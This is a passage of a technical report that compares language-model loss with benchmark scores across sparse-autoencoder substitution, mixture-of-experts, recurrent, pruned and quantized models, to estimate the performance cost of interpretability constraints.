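Tasks rank differently by ratio than by the share of above-chance score lost. WinoGrande loses more than half its above-chance score but has one of the lowest ratios, because ordinary models improve slowly on it.

The ratio runs from 15 to over 67, whereas it would be the same on every test if models of both kinds with the same loss got the same scores. The two highest ratios are for MMLU and ARC, which test exam and school knowledge, but these results don't establish that the autoencoders harm knowledge more than other abilities, because the models also differ in their training. The LLaMA models learned from educational web text, which raises scores on exam questions for a given amount of compute. Google also trained Gemma on far more text than is efficient for such a small model, which inflates all the ratios.

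### One layer or twenty-six

Park and colleagues name the autoencoders but not the layers where they inserted them, and they report no loss for the damaged model. The missing loss is the more serious omission because readers can't check whether it would have predicted these scores.

Park and colleagues' first experiment probably rebuilt many layers at once, and quite possibly all of them. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope* page, a copy of the release notes, lists autoencoders with 65,000 features for all 26 layers of the model, but lists those with 262,144 features only for layer 12. The second experiment, on 14 groups of MMLU subjects, used the larger size, so it must have changed only one layer. Average accuracy fell from 43.4% to 39.5%, a loss of about 21% of the above-chance score. That is much smaller than the 59% loss or the near-total collapse in the first experiment, which suggests that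 the first experiment changed more layers.

The one-layer experiment is also a better test of whether the damage is concentrated in particular subjects, because everything except the autoencoder stays the same. There is little sign that this autoencoder removed knowledge of some subjects and kept others. In 12 of the 14 subject groups, Gemma lost between 16% and 31% of its above-chance score. It lost a smaller share in computer science and chemistry, where its original scores were only 7 to 12 points above chance. The raw drops vary more, from 0.4 points in computer science to 8.3 in business, but Gemma did much better in business to begin with.

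Damage accumulates quickly when researchers replace activations at several layers with autoencoder reconstructions. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted public autoencoders into Llama 3.1 8B at evenly spaced layers. The loss was 3.55 nats with three autoencoders, almost 10 with five and 7.83 with seven. The sets of layers differed, which may be why seven did less harm than five. A model with a loss of 10 nats predicts worse than one that uses word frequencies alone and ignores context.

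This also suggests why rebuilding the residual stream harmed Gemma so much more than rebuilding the MLP outputs. An error in an MLP output enters a residual stream that still contains the original input and everything the attention layers have added. Rebuilding the residual stream leaves later layers with only the approximation. The next autoencoder then has to reconstruct a state that already contains errors, unlike the states it was trained on, and adds an error of its own.

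### Why the errors do so much harm

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor predictor of its effect on the loss. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) cites an experiment by Gurnee (2024), who replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their autoencoder reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions raised the loss two to four times as much as the random points did. The difference was smaller for attention outputs than for the residual stream.

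One plausible explanation is geometric. An activation in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and a random error spreads over all of these dimensions. Its typical size along any one direction is only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 1/28, of its total length. If the next word depends on the direction that marks the text as French, a random error barely moves the activation along that direction. But if an autoencoder has no feature for French, its whole error could lie along that direction. Gurnee did not settle on a cause, and a missing feature is only one possibility.

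Later work supports the idea that the errors are systematic. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a simple linear map, which would be impossible if the error were pure noise. The other half may include errors that the autoencoder introduces, rather than features it fails to capture. The researchers also found that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

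Systematic errors matter here because an average loss can hide damage to a few important tokens. In Gurnee's data, many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random error of the same size, but many others did far more. The worst cases seemed to depend on context, and rare tokens were no more affected than common ones, which suggests that autoencoders don't simply drop rare words. They could still drop rare facts, which are often expressed in common words, but these measurements don't test that.

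### Repairing the damage

Two methods recover part of the lost performance. In the first, Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and adjusted the language model with low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes $Wx + ABx$. They trained the model to bring its predictions with the autoencoder closer to its original predictions. After only 15 million tokens, the gap in loss between the model with the autoencoder and the original model had shrunk by 30% to 55%, depending on the model, the layer and the autoencoder.

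They also report task scores for three sizes of Gemma 2, so this is one of the few experiments with evidence on both loss and tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give estimated parameter penalties, calculated as for MONET by finding the size at which an ordinary Gemma model would have the same score.

| Model and test | Original | With autoencoder | After adaptation | Penalty before | Penalty after |
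|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | – | – |
| 2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 | – | – |
| 9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 | over 3 | 2.0 |

(The original 2B scores differ from those of Park and colleagues, presumably because the two teams ran the tests differently, so scores from the two papers shouldn't be mixed.)

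Adaptation recovered between 26% and 45% of the lost points across these six comparisons. This is close to the 30% to 55% recovered for loss, so on these two tests the improvement in loss was a decent guide to the improvement in scores. Results were mixed on TruthfulQA, which uses questions that people often answer wrongly because of common false beliefs. The adapted 27B model did worse than the unadapted one on three of four measures, though by less than two standard errors each time.

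The penalties are less even. At both sizes where the calculation is possible, HellaSwag has a larger penalty than MMLU, the reverse of the order in Park and colleagues' experiment. If the sampling errors are independent, each difference is a little under two standard errors. Google also trained the three Gemma models on different amounts of text, and the MMLU score rises by only 2.1 points from 9B to 27B, so interpolating between those sizes is fragile. Still, this comparison stays within one model family, so it deserves more weight than the one between Gemma and LLaMA. If the penalty is uneven here, it falls more heavily on judging plausible endings to everyday scenes than on exam knowledge.

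The other kind of repair changes the autoencoder. Researchers normally train it only to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, so the errors that most affect the model's predictions get no extra weight. They train an "end-to-end" autoencoder on the model's predictions as well, which takes much more compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that adding this end-to-end training for just the last 25 million tokens cut the gap in loss by 20% to 50%, about as much as using it throughout.

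Combining this fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation helped little more. Karvonen infers that the different methods fix the same easily corrected error. Part of the penalty in older substitution experiments, probably including the GPT-4 figure, therefore comes from a poor training objective. The rest has been harder to remove and may be closer to the true penalty for describing an activation with a few features.

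A repair is less useful if it makes the features harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues tested the adapted model with SAEBench, a set of tests of how well features correspond to concepts. Scores improved on some measures and stayed almost the same on others, including how well a language model could explain the features (0.832 before adaptation and 0.830 after). Karvonen found clear gains on some measures and losses on others.

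These tests have reliability problems, however. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. At some settings, both measures gave lower scores as an autoencoder trained for longer. Most of the improvements that Chen and colleagues report are on these two measures. Their other notable gain, from 0.732 to 0.760 on a test of identifying concepts from single features, is less than 0.035, the smallest difference between single runs that Chanin considers reliable for a similar autoencoder. The safest conclusion is that adaptation did not obviously harm readability.

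### A good loss and a failed exam

Loss fails most clearly as a guide in a model that handles both images and text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for five middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. The model turns a picture into a series of image tokens and processes them together with the words of the question. They then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstructions, either on the image tokens only or at every position.

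Accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell slightly when only the activations at image tokens were reconstructed. When activations at every position were reconstructed, accuracy fell to near chance and the model could no longer give a coherent response. Loss recovered was still about as good as in comparable work on text-only models.

Loss recovered makes the autoencoders look better than they are, but this only partly explains the collapse on the exam questions. Rajaram and colleagues had trained the autoencoders mostly on image captions with simple instructions, and measured the loss on more captions of the same kind. The exam questions were more complex multiple-choice problems, and the researchers think this mismatch probably caused the collapse. The features were also very sparse, with an average of about five active per token, which limits how much unusual content they can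 represent.

This case is consistent with the idea that equal loss brings equal scores, since that idea assumes the loss is measured on text like the task. But it shows how easily a developer could be misled. A team that uses ordinary web text to make a model interpretable, and reports a small penalty on the same kind of text, could still find that the model fails on long tool outputs or unusual code.

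### A model that never adapted

All of these experiments damage a model whose weights were tuned to different activations. A model trained with sparse features from the start could arrange its computation to suit them, perhaps by giving up details that the features represent badly. Low-rank adaptation is evidence for this, because a small correction trained on 15 million tokens removed about a third of the damage. Adapting only the layer immediately after the autoencoder achieved 88% of that improvement.

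Chen and colleagues cite two projects that trained a language model and its autoencoders together. Both found that joint training lowered the loss with the autoencoders inserted, but only in toy models. MONET provides similar evidence. It trails its ordinary counterparts by about one point on average, while Gemma lost about ten when Park and colleagues replaced its MLP outputs with reconstructions. This comparison is inexact because the two designs may not be equally readable. The substitution penalty at a given layer probably overstates what a company would lose by training a readable model from the start.

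In another respect it is too optimistic, because an autoencoder at one layer makes only that layer's state readable. Following a whole computation in GPT-4 would require rebuilding more layers, and the results from Llama suggest that, without adaptation, this would raise the penalty far above ten. Adaptation reduced Llama's loss with seven autoencoders from 7.83 nats to 2.78, which is still higher than the 2.45 nats of the adapted model with three.

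The experiments also can't separate the penalty due to interpretability from the penalty due to flaws in current autoencoders. The forum post *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several possible reasons for poor scores. Researchers may be bad at training autoencoders, the model may need more active features than a person can comfortably read, or some of the information may be too dense for sparse features to represent at all. If poor training is the cause, the penalty should shrink as methods improve, but a penalty caused by dense information would persist however good the training became.

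This method remains largely untested on the abilities that matter most commercially. Neither Park and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested the altered Gemma models on multi-step written mathematics, programming or tool use. Multiple-choice questions may understate the damage, because in a long solution the model has to build on its own earlier mistakes. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes a newer collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3, whose larger models can solve many problems that need long solutions. Researchers could find out with little compute whether reasoning suffers more than the loss implies by running one of those models on GSM8K with and without rebuilt activations, and recording both its accuracy and its loss on correct worked solutions.

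## Mixture-of-experts and recurrent models compared at equal loss

Developers usually change a language model's architecture to save compute, and they have tested such changes in larger and better-matched experiments than anyone has run on interpretable models. Mixture-of-experts models are one example, and several interpretable designs, including MoE-X and MONET, share their sparsity. Recurrent models process text in order and keep a fixed-size summary of it, so they can't access every earlier word as attention does. Both differ from an ordinary transformer far more than a model with relocated normalization layers does, so they are a harder test of the idea that task scores depend only on loss. The idea holds fairly well on short multiple-choice tests. It fails when models without attention have to recall earlier text, and there is good evidence that it also fails on mathematics and code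 in models that do little computation per token.

### Facts at equal loss

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Its sparsity is the share of experts it doesn't use for a given token, so a model that uses 2 of 64 experts has a sparsity of about 97%. Compared with an ordinary (dense) model of equal loss, it usually has more total parameters and fewer active ones, so it can store more while doing less computation per token.

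In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models on about 65 billion tokens of mostly educational text and another on about the same amount of mathematics. The mixture-of-experts models had 8 to 64 experts per layer (one had 256) and used two per token. At equal validation perplexity, they answered factual questions from memory better than dense models did, and performed about as well on mathematics and on everyday-reasoning tests such as HellaSwag.

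Two artificial tasks suggest a reason. In the first, models memorised an invented phone book, and how large a book they could memorise depended on their total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the second, models had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Accuracy depended on active parameters, and extra experts helped little.

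Jelassi and colleagues also prove versions of both results for models with one layer. Detecting a two-step path takes a minimum width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), however many experts there are. A layer's parameters grow with the square of its width $m$, so if $K$ experts have to fit into the parameters of one dense layer,

$$K\,m_{\text{sparse}}^2 = m_{\text{dense}}^2, \qquad m_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{m_{\text{dense}}}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

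With 64 experts the width falls to an eighth, which can be too narrow for the task. But memorising $n$ arbitrary labels takes roughly $n$ parameters in a dense model and only about $\sqrt{nm}$ active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, where $m$ is the width. For a million labels and a width of 1,000, that is about 32,000 active parameters.

Two later studies found that mixture-of-experts models had no advantage on facts at equal loss. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with sparsities from 0 to 98% on budgets of $3 \times 10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ operations. Scores on their knowledge tests, ARC and TruthfulQA, followed loss in the same way at every sparsity, but neither test requires many obscure facts. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, used TriviaQA, which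 requires more of them, and found that the error rate also followed training loss and hardly depended on sparsity.

The training text is my best candidate for the disagreement over TriviaQA-style questions, if one has to be picked.

The natural-language corpus in *Mixture of Parrots* included Wikipedia and the training questions of the same benchmarks, so a model with more storage could answer more questions correctly just by memorizing more. Wikipedia supplied about 3% of the tokens in Nakamura and colleagues' corpus, while mathematics and scientific papers supplied well over half. Neither team trained on the other's corpus, so this explanation remains a guess.

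### Mathematics, code and reading

Nakamura and colleagues trained 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and the number each token used from 2 to 16. As they added experts and kept everything else fixed, training loss fell steadily and HellaSwag scores rose. GSM8K accuracy rose at first and then, in some series, fell while the loss was still improving. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better on GSM8K.

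All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the decline, because the models' loss on the correct answers also got worse. A developer would have noticed the problem by tracking that loss, but not by tracking the average loss over all training text, which only improved.

The pattern survived most of the checks:

- Removing GSM8K's training problems and their synthetic variants from the corpus left it in place, although the trend changed somewhat after further training.
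- Taking the most common of 128 answers raised accuracy but did not remove the decline. Neither did reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.
- In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python, HumanEval and MBPP behaved like GSM8K. Once active compute was large, denser models wrote more correct programs, even though sparser ones had lower loss.

Part of the cause is a shortage of data. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. In a layer that uses two of its 128 experts for each token, each expert processes on average only 2 billion tokens. The researchers expect that more text could shift the best design back towards sparsity. But models that used more experts per token also did better at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so computation per token seems to matter separately.

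Optimisation settings had a similar effect. At equal training loss, a lower learning rate and smaller initial weights gave better mathematics scores and left factual recall almost unchanged. A constraint that forces developers to retune these settings could therefore change reasoning scores for a reason unrelated to readability.

*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) adds "null" experts that do nothing, so that a model can use less compute on some tokens and more on others while the average stays constant. Training loss kept falling as the share of null experts grew, but the average score on ten benchmarks peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. The benchmarks combine images and text, so this result only indirectly supports the findings on mathematics.

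Abnar and colleagues found their clearest exception in reading comprehension. On SQuAD and CoQA, which ask questions about a supplied passage, denser models did better than sparser ones with the same loss. Results on everyday-reasoning tests showed no clear direction. The team suspects that sparser models do too little computation per token to process the passage well. Another possibility is that a sparser model of equal loss tends to be narrower, which makes its attention layers smaller.

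To see whether longer written reasoning could make up for this, the team tested released Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K, using worked examples of different lengths to vary how much the models wrote. As solutions got longer, accuracy rose from 20% to 70% in the 14-billion-parameter dense model and from 1% to 5% in the smallest. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.7 billion active parameters gained more per word than dense models of that active size would. This may be because it was stronger than its active size suggests, since stronger dense models also gained more per word. The team did not match these models on loss.

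### Why the mixture-of-experts results differ

The papers disagree less than their summaries suggest, and part of the apparent disagreement comes from labelling tasks differently. *Mixture of Parrots* counts HellaSwag as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation. All three teams found that HellaSwag scores depend on loss and hardly at all on sparsity.

Abnar and colleagues found a single relation between pretraining loss and downstream performance on most tasks because of their evaluation format. Their equal-loss comparisons used short answers and included no mathematics or programming, so they don't contradict the decline on GSM8K.

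The results conflict on mathematics, where Jelassi and colleagues found that dense and sparse models performed equally well at equal perplexity. Model size could explain the difference. Their mixture-of-experts models had at most a few hundred million active parameters, while the largest of the later models had nearly 7 billion, by a rough count. Among those later models, sparsity helped mathematics in the smaller ones and hurt it only in the larger ones. A small-scale result in *DECO* (2026) fits this explanation. A sparse model had slightly worse perplexity than its dense counterpart (30.14 against 29.76) but slightly better average accuracy (38.65% against 38.03%).

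Data may matter just as much. The mathematics models in *Mixture of Parrots* were trained almost entirely on mathematical text, and their perplexity was measured on that text, so equal perplexity means equal skill at predicting mathematics. In a mixed corpus, extra experts can lower the average loss by storing facts, so two models can have equal overall loss but unequal loss on mathematics. The code experiments are evidence against this being the full explanation, because about three-quarters of their corpus was Python. But those models were trained on the Python four times, which gives a model with a large storage capacity more chance to memorise it.

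### Recall from earlier text

Recurrent models and their relatives have a more specific weakness in recalling earlier text. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, most of the gap between attention and its less compute-intensive alternatives came from recall tokens, which repeat a phrase from earlier in the passage. Interpolating between attention models with 125 million and 360 million parameters converts the alternatives' losses into compute penalties. The table gives these penalties for three alternatives with about 350 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. RWKV is usually described as recurrent, and H3 and Hyena combine long filters with multiplication.

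| Model | Penalty, all tokens | Penalty, recall tokens | Penalty, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 1.4 | over 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Hyena | 1.2 | over 2.0 | 0.9 |
| RWKV | 0.9 | over 1.7 | under 0.7 |

RWKV needs slightly less training compute than a model with attention to reach the same average loss. On recall tokens, even the 125-million-parameter attention model beats it, so the table gives only a lower limit on its penalty there, and the true penalty is probably much larger. The 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model that lost to a 70-million-parameter attention model on these tokens had also trained on five times as much text, which puts its penalty on them at roughly 100 or more.

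Copying a passage requires this kind of recall at every token, so the deficit compounds. The average loss on recall tokens was 0.69 nats with attention and 1.34 with RWKV. If those averages applied to each token of a ten-token string, RWKV would be $e^{6.5} \approx 665$ times less likely to copy it exactly. The real factor would differ because deliberate copying is easier than predicting an average recall token, and errors are not independent.

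Arora and colleagues prove that filter-based models need more width to look up many items as the text gets longer, whereas attention can do it at a fixed width. In their tests of released models with up to 7 billion parameters, RWKV's accuracy fell sharply as the number of items to look up increased, while attention models' accuracy held steady.

Adding a little attention closes most of the gap with the ordinary transformer. A filter-based model beat the transformer on overall perplexity when fewer than 10% of its layers included an operation that responds to repeated phrases. Hybrids that learned where to apply sparse attention closed up to 97.4% of the gap.

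Hybrids also work at a much larger scale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The model matched the MMLU score of Olmo 3, an attention model of the same size, with 49% fewer tokens, and after full training it beat Olmo 3 in every group of tests. The recurrent layers replaced attention layers that already covered only nearby text, so the hybrid gave up less attention than the three-to-one ratio suggests.

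### Architecture against training data

Two broad comparisons of architectures reached opposite conclusions. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten designs on the same web text, then fine-tuned them on three sets of language tests. They concluded that a design can do well on pretraining perplexity and still transfer poorly. The table compares models with almost identical pretraining losses.

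| Model | Parameters | Loss (nats) | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large | 0.7 billion | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer, large | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, keeps attention and nearly matches the ordinary model. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers that read the input, and the MLP-Mixer replaces attention in those layers with a fixed way of mixing positions. Both score much lower than the ordinary model at the same loss. Tay and colleagues point out that many SuperGLUE tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text, and that designs such as convolutions are badly suited to this.

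These runs all had the same number of training steps, so their compute can be compared directly. By loss, the Funnel model has a compute penalty of about 1.2. Interpolating between ordinary models on each of the three sets of tests gives a penalty of 7 to 8. The loss-based figure would understate the penalty on these tests by a factor of about six, even though the penalty is nearly the same on all three. The MLP-Mixer's penalty is 1.4 by loss and over 39 on GLUE.

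Fine-tuning may have exaggerated some of these gaps. As ALBERT, which shares weights across layers, grew larger, it got better at prediction but worse at downstream tasks, with its SQuAD score falling from 77.1 to 27.3. A drop that large looks more like a training failure than a gradual loss of ability.

*LLMs on the Line* reports the contrary result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints of Llama and GPT models, which use attention, and of Mamba, a recurrent design known as a state-space model. For each configuration they fitted a curve

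$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on ordinary text, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on correct answers, and each $E$ is a floor. The training data moved this curve far more than the architecture did. The next table shows matched pairs with about 420 million parameters, with all losses in nats.

| Training data | Model | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
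|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

The models trained on the Pile and those trained on C4 predict FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, almost equally well, but the C4 models do better on HellaSwag and worse on MMLU, regardless of architecture. This is strong evidence that comparisons between models trained on different data, such as Steerling-8B and its peers, can't isolate the effect of a constraint.

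The evidence that architecture doesn't matter is weaker. On ARC-Easy, Mamba is 0.46 nats ahead of Llama when both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, and about 0.1 nats behind when they are trained on either of the other two corpora. These gaps are small compared with the effect of data, but a developer might still care about them.

More importantly, the tests were short multiple-choice questions, which hardly require a model to retrieve anything from earlier in the text. A Mamba model could have a serious recall deficit and still fall on Llama's curve. Mamba also mixes positions in a way that depends on the input, unlike the MLP-Mixer. The two studies are compatible if architecture matters mainly when it restricts access to the text and the task needs that access.

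Work from 2026 still differs on how closely loss tracks capability. Lourie and colleagues rely on *LLMs on the Line* for the correspondence between perplexity and capability. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a new design that had a lower loss than Olmo 3 7B after the first stage of training and scored 2.45 points higher on average. In the second stage, some of its models scored worse as their losses fell, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the training data and the tests. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) presents a model that reuses a pool of layers in different orders, and notes that models which reason internally in this way often have a higher loss but strong task scores.

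### Which interpretability constraints resemble these designs

Like mixture-of-experts models, weight-sparse transformers have limited active compute, but they lack the extra stored parameters. If a model with one weight in 1,000 nonzero needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model with equal loss, then the number of multiplications per token that affect its output is between a tenth of the ordinary model's and about the same. Near the lower end, the GSM8K results suggest that it would be worse at mathematics than its loss implies. Its number of nonzero weights is reduced by the same factor, so the advantage on facts that *Mixture of Parrots* reports for mixture-of-experts models gives no reason to expect good factual recall.

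The attention matrices in these models are also mostly zeros. Each position can still attend to any earlier position in the context window, so the models are more like a transformer with weaker attention than a recurrent model. A test on recall tokens would measure how much weaker their attention is.

MoE-X is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model in the relevant respects, so the results above should apply to it fairly directly. It is less clear how they apply to MONET. Its parameter and operation counts are close to those of its dense counterpart, but much of its computation has no effect on the output. Because 512 experts share each expert part, the data shortage that hurt very sparse models should be milder.

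Sparse autoencoders, codebook features and strict concept bottlenecks limit the information that can pass through a layer. When an autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, attention in later layers retrieves approximations of earlier tokens. If the autoencoder has no feature for an unusual surname, the model may find the right position but retrieve the wrong name. The result could resemble the recall deficit of a recurrent model, even though the attention layers are intact. Placing a bottleneck just before the output avoids this problem because no later attention layer depends on it.

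Softmax linear units change the activation function and Steerling's concept module changes the output, but neither limits active compute or attention. Tay and colleagues tested ordinary modifications in the same two places, using gated linear units at the activation function and a mixture of softmaxes at the output. The modified models scored about as well on downstream tasks as a transformer with the same loss, except for one gated model that scored about five points lower on SuperGLUE. A penalty measured in loss is therefore more likely to carry over to tasks for these two designs than for ones that limit compute or attention.

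Loss may still not rank similar designs correctly. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares methods that restrict weight matrices, or the updates to them, to a small number of independent directions, while leaving attention in place. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size, but CoLA scored higher in several task categories even though it was not among the best two on perplexity. Across 90 checkpoints, predictions from perplexity alone still had a correlation of about 0.87 with task performance. A developer can probably use loss to tell a constraint of this kind that harms performance slightly from one that harms it a lot, but would need task scores to choose between two with nearly the same loss.

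## Perplexity and task scores in pruned and quantized models

Developers often shrink a finished language model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Both restrict a model's weights, as some interpretability constraints do, and they are useful for comparison because the same model exists with and without the restriction. Researchers have also tested compressed models on many more tasks than they have interpretable models. Mild compression lowers scores only slightly on most tests. Heavier compression can greatly lower scores on obscure facts, competition mathematics and code while perplexity on ordinary text rises only slightly. Some of this unevenness also appears in smaller ordinary models, so it is weaker evidence of task-specific penalties than it seems from the raw scores.

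### How pruning and quantization change the weights

SparseGPT, a widely used pruning method, runs a sample of text through the model and records the activations $X$ that enter each layer. It then looks for a sparse matrix $\widetilde{W}$ that changes the layer's output as little as possible:

$$\min_{\widetilde{W}} \lVert WX - \widetilde{W}X \rVert^2$$

The sample is called calibration data. Neither SparseGPT nor Wanda, a simpler method, retrains the model. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones, while Wanda leaves them unchanged.

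Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ values, so for a group of weights between −0.3 and 0.3, the values are 0.04 apart with 4 bits and about 0.09 apart with 3. The common methods GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data to reduce the harm from rounding.

### Facts and in-context learning

The first broad tests date from 2023. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters to find the highest sparsity (share of weights deleted) that kept average accuracy within 5% of the original. The last column below gives the average rise in loss, calculated from the models' perplexities on web text.

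| Test | Highest sparsity within 5% | Rise in loss at that sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 30% | 0.02 nats |
| WebQuestions, from memory | 40% | 0.05 |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting passage | 50% | 0.11 |
| Natural Questions, with a supporting passage | 60% | 0.27 |
| Passages that contradict a known fact | 70% | 0.67 |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples | 60% | 0.27 |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% | 0.67 |

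Recall from memory failed well before the ability to use information in the prompt. This contrast is less certain for the two rule-learning tests, because models can score points on them by guessing. The linear rule has two possible answers, so a model that scores 70% could lose 3.5 points, more than a sixth of its 20-point margin over chance, and still be within the 5% tolerance. The passage tests are better evidence because models can score almost nothing on them by guessing.

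Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while a small set of weights may be enough for many kinds of in-context learning. In LLaMA-13B, pruning 60% of the MLP layers hurt performance on trivia more than pruning 60% of the attention layers did, but the two hurt rule learning about equally. The MLP layers hold more weights, which could explain part of the difference on trivia.

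The same order appeared among ordinary OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered the score on recalling facts from memory by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion could replace the largest one on questions with a supporting passage. So the early decline in fact recall under pruning doesn't show that pruning is especially bad for it. OPT-30B with half its weights deleted has a perplexity of 11.4, close to the intact OPT-13B's 11.5. Comparing their trivia scores would compare models at nearly equal loss, but the study compares models by size.

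Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, were more critical of perplexity. They tested Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, and saw no significant change in perplexity until 45% to 60% of the weights were removed. Accuracy on factual questions had already fallen by more than 5% at 30% to 35% sparsity. MMLU scores stayed within 5% of the uncompressed model's up to somewhere between 20% and 40% sparsity. With supporting documents in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed within that limit up to about 40% sparsity and the 13-billion-parameter model up to about 50%. Even 8-bit quantization reduced accuracy on factual questions by 8% to 10%.

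Part of the problem is that people can misread perplexity. Jin and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B's perplexity rose from 6.6 to 7.8 at 50% sparsity, which looks small on a graph that also shows failed models with perplexities in the hundreds. On the curve without a floor that Madsen and colleagues fitted to left-to-right models, that rise is equivalent to cutting training compute to about a quarter. The conversion is rough because the models and text differ, but a cut of that size would noticeably lower many task scores.

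Jaiswal and colleagues pruned Vicuna-13B to the same number of weights as Vicuna-7B, and one of their results supports the idea that a pruned model behaves like a smaller ordinary one. The model pruned with SparseGPT scored 46.3% on MMLU, against 46.7% for the unpruned 7B model. Deleting the smallest weights without calibration data gave only 31.7%, so the score at a fixed sparsity depends heavily on the pruning method.

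### Exam knowledge and written mathematics

Newer work seems to reverse the order. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that compression largely preserves knowledge and does more harm to multi-step reasoning. The table gives some of its scores for Llama 3.1 8B and, in brackets, the share of the original's above-chance score that each version keeps. Nvidia made the Minitron models by removing either half the layers ("depth") or part of each layer ("width"), then training the smaller model to imitate the original.

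| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 |
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | 61.2 (100%) | 73.3 (95%) | 22.0 (73%) |
| 50% pruned, SparseGPT | 48.3 (64%) | 36.9 (48%) | 8.4 (28%) |
| 50% pruned, Wanda | 40.6 (43%) | 19.5 (25%) | 7.6 (25%) |
| Minitron, width | 58.0 (91%) | 51.6 (67%) | 12.4 (41%) |
| Minitron, depth | 60.9 (99%) | 30.0 (39%) | 5.6 (19%) |

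Mathematics scores fall further than exam-knowledge scores in every row. But von Rad and colleagues measure retention as a share of raw accuracy, which overstates retention on multiple-choice tests because guessing earns some points. The Wanda model keeps 66% of its raw MMLU score but only 43% of its above-chance score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, it keeps 70% of its raw score, but the resulting accuracy of 23.3% is no better than guessing.

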